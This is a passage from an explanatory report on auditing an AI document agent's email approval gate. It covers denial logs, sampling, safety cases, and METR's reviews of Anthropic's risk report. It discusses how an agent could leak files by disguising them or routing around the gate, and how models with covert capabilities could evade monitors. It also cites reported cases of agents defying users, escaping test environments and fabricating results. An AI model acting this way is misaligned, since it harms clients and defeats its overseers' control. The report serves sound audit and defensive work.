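Suppose the auditor picks 59 of the 400 denials at random and finds a matching request in the outside ledger for every one. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 400 were invented. This is a worthwhile check on the log, but it doesn't measure how many violations the gate missed.

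To find missed violations, the auditor has to start from requests or from effects. Effects cover more routes, but it may be harder to tell who caused them. In Zhao's constructed case, an email is missing from the agent's log, and the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it or a person did from the same account. The firm could avoid this by giving the agent its own account.

Zhao recommends that, before looking at any records, auditors agree with the operator on how they will decide the claim. If a log is missing, they should report that as a separate record-keeping failure, not as a policy violation.

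Under AS 2201, an auditor who can't carry out the necessary procedures must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. By that standard, if the firm provides only the denial log, the auditor should not give an opinion on whether the gate works.

### Sampling for rare violations

Auditors can rarely check everything by hand, so they often use attribute sampling. They check each item in a random sample for a yes-or-no property, such as whether an invoice has the required signature, and draw a conclusion about the failure rate in the whole population. They first decide the highest failure rate they could accept. If that is 5% and they want 95% confidence, a sample of 59 items with no failures is enough to conclude that the rate is acceptable. If they found one failure, they would need a sample of 93 to reach the same conclusion.

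This method is designed for fairly common lapses that each do limited damage. At the firm, a 5% failure rate among allowed emails would mean 9,980 missed violations in a quarter. If the gate had missed 20 violations, a sample of 59 allowed emails would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. If it had missed 720, the chance would be only 19%. Much larger samples help, but they soon become impractical for a person to read.

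Deliberate violations are even harder to detect, because whoever commits them may try to make them look normal. An agent trying to leak a file could give it the name of an approved document, and a hurried reviewer might accept it. Auditors sometimes examine everything from a few selected days, but a sample of five days from the quarter would probably miss violations that all took place on one afternoon.

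For a gate with fixed rules, the auditor can often avoid sampling. A program could re-perform every decision to allow an email by comparing the recipient and content hash of all 199,600 allowed emails with the approvals in force at the time. A person would need to review only the mismatches. The auditor should write the program from the policy's text, because a copy of the gate's code would repeat the gate's mistakes. The program still couldn't find requests missing from the records or detect that somebody had approved the wrong address.

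Where software can't recognise a violation, the auditor can search where violations are most likely, such as among emails that the agent sent soon after a denial in the same task, or emails to addresses that staff had approved only minutes earlier. This search may find violations that a random sample would miss, but it can't provide a reliable estimate of the total number. Under the PCAOB's 2010 standard, auditors should also make their choice of tests somewhat unpredictable, for example by carrying some out unannounced, which prevents a firm from switching its gate to stricter settings just for the day of the test.

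### What logging rules ask for

An auditor can start from requests only if someone has recorded them. Zhao reviewed the emerging rules on AI logs as they stood in September 2026. The rules differ in legal force, and none is known to require a separate record of denials.

| Document | Status | Does it mention denials? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, with duties that begin in 2027 and 2028 | No, it refers to events in general |
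| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging | Final draft | Unclear, as Zhao couldn't read the text |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging | Awaiting approval | Unclear, for the same reason |
| AIMS, an IETF draft on managing the identity of AI agents | Work in progress, with no legal force | Not as a separate category, but it asks for the authorisation decision, which may be a refusal |

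Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A document agent at an ordinary firm may well fall outside both groups. For systems that qualify, the logs have to help people identify risks and monitor operation, so a provider could reasonably decide to include denials. But Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

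The AIMS draft comes closest to describing a usable denial record. It requires tamper-evident audit records that should let someone reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had. But it leaves the policy and the definition of compliance to each deployment, and its minimum record fields omit a request's arguments.

NIST's draft guidance on public documentation for AI covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems for later, so its templates have no defined field for an approval gate. Zhao proposed that NIST ask developers what determines whether an action requested by a model takes effect. Zhao also wants standards to require a second writer to log every important class of action, and regular comparisons of the two records.

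### Records that don't answer the question

Even a log that satisfies these rules may not contain what an auditor needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple checks accept a record as sufficient evidence just because it exists. Its 64 synthetic cases cover eight types of record, including the log of a firewall that screens an agent's tool calls, much like the firm's gate. Each case includes a question about one decision, such as who authorised an action or which policy applied. Eight cases contain all the evidence needed to answer the question. In the other 56, Solozobov removed some of the evidence or introduced a contradiction.

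One check accepted any case that included a trace of the agent's activity. It accepted 56 cases and was wrong about 48 of them, which is 75% of all cases tested. A check for records in a valid format did equally badly. A check for a ledger, such as a signed or hash-chained log, was wrong in 32 cases, or 50%. When the only missing evidence was the policy behind the decision, all three checks accepted every case.

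These percentages depend heavily on the mix of cases, since a check that accepted everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases. Two stricter checks accepted only the eight complete cases. One required a full set of documents, and the other applied a validation rule suited to each type of record.

One of the questions is what action the agent requested and whether the system allowed, blocked or carried it out. Solozobov also built a scoring program that assessed each kind of evidence separately, and it was least accurate on this question. It correctly determined whether the evidence was sufficient in only 16 of 64 cases, compared with 56 of 64 for the question of which data or tools the agent had touched. An auditor should be wary of using similar software to certify a denial log. But Solozobov wrote the cases, the answer key and the scoring program alone, so the results show how these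 checks can fail, not how often auditors make the same mistakes.

### The White House accord

External audits of AI controls have recently become a political commitment in the US. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls operate as intended, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the other three layers. The internal team and the external auditor would both need evidence of what auditors call operating effectiveness.

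The companies later agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have standards to audit against. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

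Auditors have complained that the accord gives them too little guidance. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that assesses technology firms, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to use defined criteria and publish the limits of what they examined. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, arguing that they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

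Both firms stand to gain, since rules on who may audit would probably favour established companies like them. Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the services it discusses. But people without that interest have noticed similar gaps. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that Illinois's AI safety law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist yet. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, had earlier recommended that AI audits evaluate claims about controls and also apply substantive criteria that don't depend on the developer's claims.

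Without criteria, two auditors could do very different work and reach the same favourable conclusion. One might read a company's log of blocked actions, confirm that the blocks happened and report that the controls work. Another might submit hundreds of prohibited requests and search for actions the controls had failed to block. Both could say they had assessed whether the controls were working, as the accord asks.

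Some auditors are already trying to combine these approaches. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and a certification body called AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The firm would get regular direct tests alongside the review of its records, although a new model or policy could still change the results between tests.

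## Where denials fit in a safety case

Client files could be at risk even if an auditor confirms that the gate worked all quarter, because the agent can send one by a route the gate doesn't cover. The firm needs a way to combine its audits, tests and logs and see what is missing. Engineers in several dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

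A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. "The gate denied 400 requests" is evidence and "the gate works" is a claim. People tend to leave out the argument connecting them. If a claim is too broad for any evidence to settle, the writers split it into subclaims, and keep splitting until a test or a record can settle each one.

Many safety case writers draw the argument in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles, evidence goes in circles, and the strategy for splitting a goal goes in a parallelogram. Other shapes hold context and assumptions. A small diamond under a goal means that it still lacks support. If the firm had only its policy and its denial log, many of its goals would need diamonds.

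### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

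The people who worked on the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the project went ahead as if the work were finished.

The firm could easily do the same. Someone who already trusts the gate will take the lack of client complaints about leaks and the 400 blocked emails in the log as confirmation that it works. But the agent could be leaking files without anyone noticing, just as the Nimrod carried its design flaws through decades of successful flights.

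### Defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method called Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this tendency. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks people writing a safety case to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. For example, if the agent can send files by script, that is a reason to doubt the claim that no file leaves without approval. Even if all 400 denials are genuine, there is reason to doubt that they show the gate works, because a gate that catches 1% of violations could have produced the same log.

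Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in a safety case's argument to be strong enough that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. If a step needs an extra assumption, the case's writers state it as a separate claim that needs support. They must respond to every defeater that somebody raises by answering it with evidence, fixing the system, narrowing the claim, or recording the doubt and explaining why it is small enough to accept.

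In later work on the method, they also ask how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and *q* is the probability if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way scores 0, and evidence that could occur only if the claim were true scores 1. The table applies this measure to the firm's gate, comparing the claim that it misses 1% of prohibited emails with the alternative that it misses 10%.

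| Evidence | Probability if the gate misses 1% | Probability if the gate misses 10% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct denials, with the number of attempts unknown | The same as for the worse gate | The same as for the better gate | 0 |
| No violations in a random sample of 300 allowed emails | 99.9% | 98.7% | 0.01 |
| 60 seeded requests, all blocked | 55% | 0.2% | 0.99 |

The score for the sample assumes that the gate also made the 80 correct denials. The better gate would then have missed about one email and the worse gate about nine, so a sample of 300 would rarely include a missed email. The seeded test scores well because a gate that misses 10% would very rarely block all 60 different requests.

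### The case for the document agent

The firm wants to claim that no client file leaves the firm without approval. To make this checkable, it limits the claim to files the agent handles and states the period and policy version covered. The claim doesn't cover mistaken approvals by staff. If someone approves the wrong recipient, the claim is still true even though the client has been harmed.

A file can leave without approval in four ways. The rules may fail to forbid a harmful action, the action may avoid the gate, the gate may wrongly allow it, or the gate may deny it but fail to stop it. The first four subclaims below rule these out, so together they establish the main claim for as long as they hold. The fifth is included because much of the evidence for the others comes from records, and the sixth because the evidence will soon be out of date.

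| Subclaim | What the denials contribute | Main defeater | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the hazards | Silent about hazards that no rule mentions | The agent shares a link to a file, and the rules cover only attachments | A list of ways a file could leave, drawn up by people who didn't write the rules |
| Every route passes the gate | Silent, though the events after a denial could refute it | The agent sends a file from a script | A network block on other routes, and attempts to get files past it |
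| The gate decides correctly | Weak support, and false denials refute it in one direction | The gate allows a type of request it should deny | Seeded tests of each type, and a second program that re-checks allowed emails |
| A denial means no effect | Support, if each denial has a matching outside record; one delivery refutes it | The email tool sends the message anyway | Mail server records for every denied request |
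| The records are true | Can't support it alone; a mismatch with an outside record refutes it | Somebody invented or removed entries | A ledger kept by a second writer |
| All this holds after updates | Support only for the gate still running | A new model, tool or policy has made old tests irrelevant | A repeat of the seeded tests after each change |

For the subclaim about rules, the firm first has to decide which requirements a gate can enforce. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes enforcing a requirement as the agent acts only if software can observe the event, apply a reasonably clear rule and intervene in time. If a requirement fails one of these tests but there is enough evidence to reconstruct what happened, an auditor can still check it afterwards. "Staff must have approved the recipient" passes all three tests. "The agent shares no more than the recipient needs"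 probably fails the test of a clear rule, because two sensible people could disagree about how it applies to a particular contract. A gate would either ignore this second requirement or enforce a crude version of it, and the denial log wouldn't show which hazards the firm had left to human judgement.

A control can also miss a whole stream of traffic without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier. The filters were presumably still blocking requests elsewhere during those months, so a company-wide count of blocks could have looked normal. To find such a gap, somebody has to list every source of traffic and check each one for signs of the filter.

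Denials are most useful for the fourth subclaim, that a denied action has no effect. Each denial tests the block even if the gate was wrong to deny the request, so the 320 false denials count as much as the 80 correct ones. If the mail server's records show no delivery for any of the 400, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.75% on the share of blocks that fail. This assumes that the blocks are reasonably independent and that the records are complete. The bound covers only the emails that the gate denied, so a retry by script would not count as a failed block.

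The safety case has to support the log's reliability with evidence other than the log itself. If the fifth subclaim rests on the firm's own log, it depends on the same record as the parts of the third, fourth and sixth subclaims that use the log. One dishonest administrator could then undermine much of the argument, even if the log is signed.

The firm's 60 blocked test emails are compatible with a miss rate as high as 4.9%, so the seeded test can't support a main claim of no unapproved emails. If the agent attempts 100 prohibited emails a quarter, the evidence supports a claim of "no more than about five unapproved emails", and only for the types of email the firm tested. The firm should either state this limit in the claim or record it as a doubt that the client has agreed to accept.

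*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar hazard, in which an agent working inside an AI company might send out sensitive information. Its main evidence comes from a red team, which deliberately designs models to get data past the controls in a simulated workplace. The case also depends on other claims, including that the red team tried hard enough and that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test. Logged denials are relevant to the last claim because they come from real use. They could show that the control was running and that its blocks held, but the estimate of how often it fails would still come from the red team.

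### Denials as a running check

A safety case relies on assumptions about how the system will behave in use, and some of them will turn out to be wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, first published in 2020, calls for companies to monitor these assumptions with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. Philip Koopman, who led the work on the standard, distinguishes these indicators from ordinary performance figures, which can change without showing that anything in the safety case is wrong.

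The total of 400 is an ordinary performance figure, but the firm can use part of it, the weekly count of correct denials, as an indicator. The firm's limit of about five unapproved emails depends on the agent attempting no more than 100 prohibited emails a quarter, or 7.7 a week. At that rate, if the gate caught every attempt and the attempts were independent, 16 or more correct denials in a week would happen by chance about once in 170 weeks. The firm could therefore commit in the safety case to reopening it after any week with 16 or more correct denials. If 16 correct denials a week continued for a quarter, a gate that missed 4.9% of attempts would let through about 11 unapproved emails, more than twice the number the client had accepted.

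A reviewer would first check whether one stuck agent had retried the same email 16 times. If the denials came from separate tasks, the firm would look for a cause, such as a new model or a batch of client files containing hostile instructions. Until it found one, it could have staff confirm every outside email. The firm has to write down the threshold and the response beforehand, because in a busy week someone will be tempted to dismiss the number.

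This indicator won't show that the gate is getting worse. A gate that starts missing most violations will log fewer correct denials, so the count will stay well below 16 while more files leak. The firm needs at least one other indicator, and the results of regular seeded tests are a good choice. A single missed test email would reopen the subclaim that the gate decides correctly. The firm should also reopen the subclaim that denied actions have no effect if even one denied email is delivered, because there is no innocent explanation for that.

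In most industries, engineers write the safety case before a product goes into use and seldom revise it. That schedule is less suited to an AI agent, whose model might change several times a year. Large safety cases also have too many claims for people to track by hand. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that links indicators to the claims they bear on and flags the affected parts for review when an indicator crosses a threshold. The researchers demonstrated it on a template for a safety case about AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

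### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the period to 15 July, is close to a safety case for the company's most capable models at the time, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. One risk it assesses is that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developers would reject, does catastrophic harm from inside an important organisation. The report sets out eight numbered claims about this risk and concludes that it is low. Anthropic had rated it very low in February.

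Several of the claims depend on controls. Anthropic lists sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, human and automated review of code changes, and after-the-fact monitoring of records of the models' work. Part of its argument is that a model trying to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and staff would then step in.

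A model that makes repeated attempts is more likely to be detected than one that tries once. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts, and a monitor covers half of them and recognises half of those it covers. Each attempt has a 25% chance of detection, so the chance of detecting at least one is 94% if the attempts are independent. But if the model can tell where the monitors are and avoids them, the chance is close to zero however often it tries. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without getting caught. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

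In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the risk report. They saw Anthropic's account of its controls, including some examples missing from the public version, but didn't examine the controls themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

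METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The examples withheld from the public also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

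A reviewer of the firm's safety case could similarly agree that the risk is low today but, if few client files have leaked because the agent seldom tries to send one, find almost no evidence that the gate would stop an agent that tried more often. This matters when the firm installs a more capable model, which may try more often. The controls would then have to prevent the leaks that the safety case already credits them with preventing.

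The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's monitors would notice what they must for the argument to hold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had failed to notice that its models had internet access during tests, and that it found the resulting break-ins only in a retrospective search after incidents at OpenAI. He also argues that dangerous misbehaviour might not stand out from the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Anthropic's own account adds to the first concern, because its first search missed transcripts that it found only in August, while assembling records to share with METR. This is some evidence that outside review is valuable, since preparing for it exposed the gap before METR had reported anything.

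METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a different part of the February report, on whether AI could automate research and development, and agreed that the risk was very low. But it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence Anthropic presented, and it was persuaded partly by its own later tests. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Someone reading a denial log would make the same mistake by assuming that no violations occurred during an hour with no records.

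An outside reviewer can get more access without the public seeing more evidence. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgement about that evidence.

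### Testing whether the record understates the risk

According to the AI news site The Decoder, by August METR had a list of 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies had defied users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. METR wanted companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

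The count of 44, like the firm's 80 correct denials, includes only cases that somebody noticed. In October 2026, METR proposed addressing this by first surveying the recorded misbehaviour and then testing whether the record understates the risk. The survey is useful by itself because one serious incident can refute a claim that such incidents don't happen. The test is necessary before anyone treats a short list of incidents as reassuring.

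The firm could apply the same idea to its emails. It would collect every known violation from its denials, its reviews of allowed emails and complaints from clients. It would then plant 20 known violations in a copy of the records and ask its reviewers to search the copy without knowing which entries were planted. If they found 13, the true number of violations would be about one and a half times the number such a search finds, assuming that real violations were as easy to spot as the planted ones. A model trying to avoid detection would make its violations harder to spot, so the firm should treat that estimate as a minimum.

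### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Some safety engineers think safety cases encourage the error that Haddon-Cave found. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show how a system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. She also found little evidence that safety cases had made systems safer.

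Defenders of safety cases reply that this bias affects any method in which a company assesses its own product. A company that only checks its product against a standard's requirements is just as likely to want a pass, and it doesn't have to write down why meeting them makes the product safe. A safety case at least gives critics a written argument to challenge. Haddon-Cave, despite his findings, wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what could go wrong.

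Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making the search for defeaters part of writing a safety case. This meets much of Leveson's objection, but the writers can still choose weak defeaters that they already know how to answer. Independent review helps only if the reviewer checks the case properly. The defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, approved BAE's work without doing so.

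In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases, because AI companies don't yet make structured claims about losing control of AI that anyone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. This is a strong objection to a safety case for a frontier model, where the argument may depend on what the model would do in situations nobody can safely create. It applies much less to the firm, which can define exactly what counts as an unapproved email and test the control by trying to send one.

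The objection about bias applies to the firm more strongly than usual, because a denial log is already a collection of the gate's successes before anyone selects evidence. One remedy is to pay a second team to argue that client files are leaving without approval. That team could also use the denial log, since 80 correct denials show that the agent keeps trying to send them out. More denials wouldn't rebut this argument, so the firm would have to point to the network block, the seeded tests and the matching mail server records.
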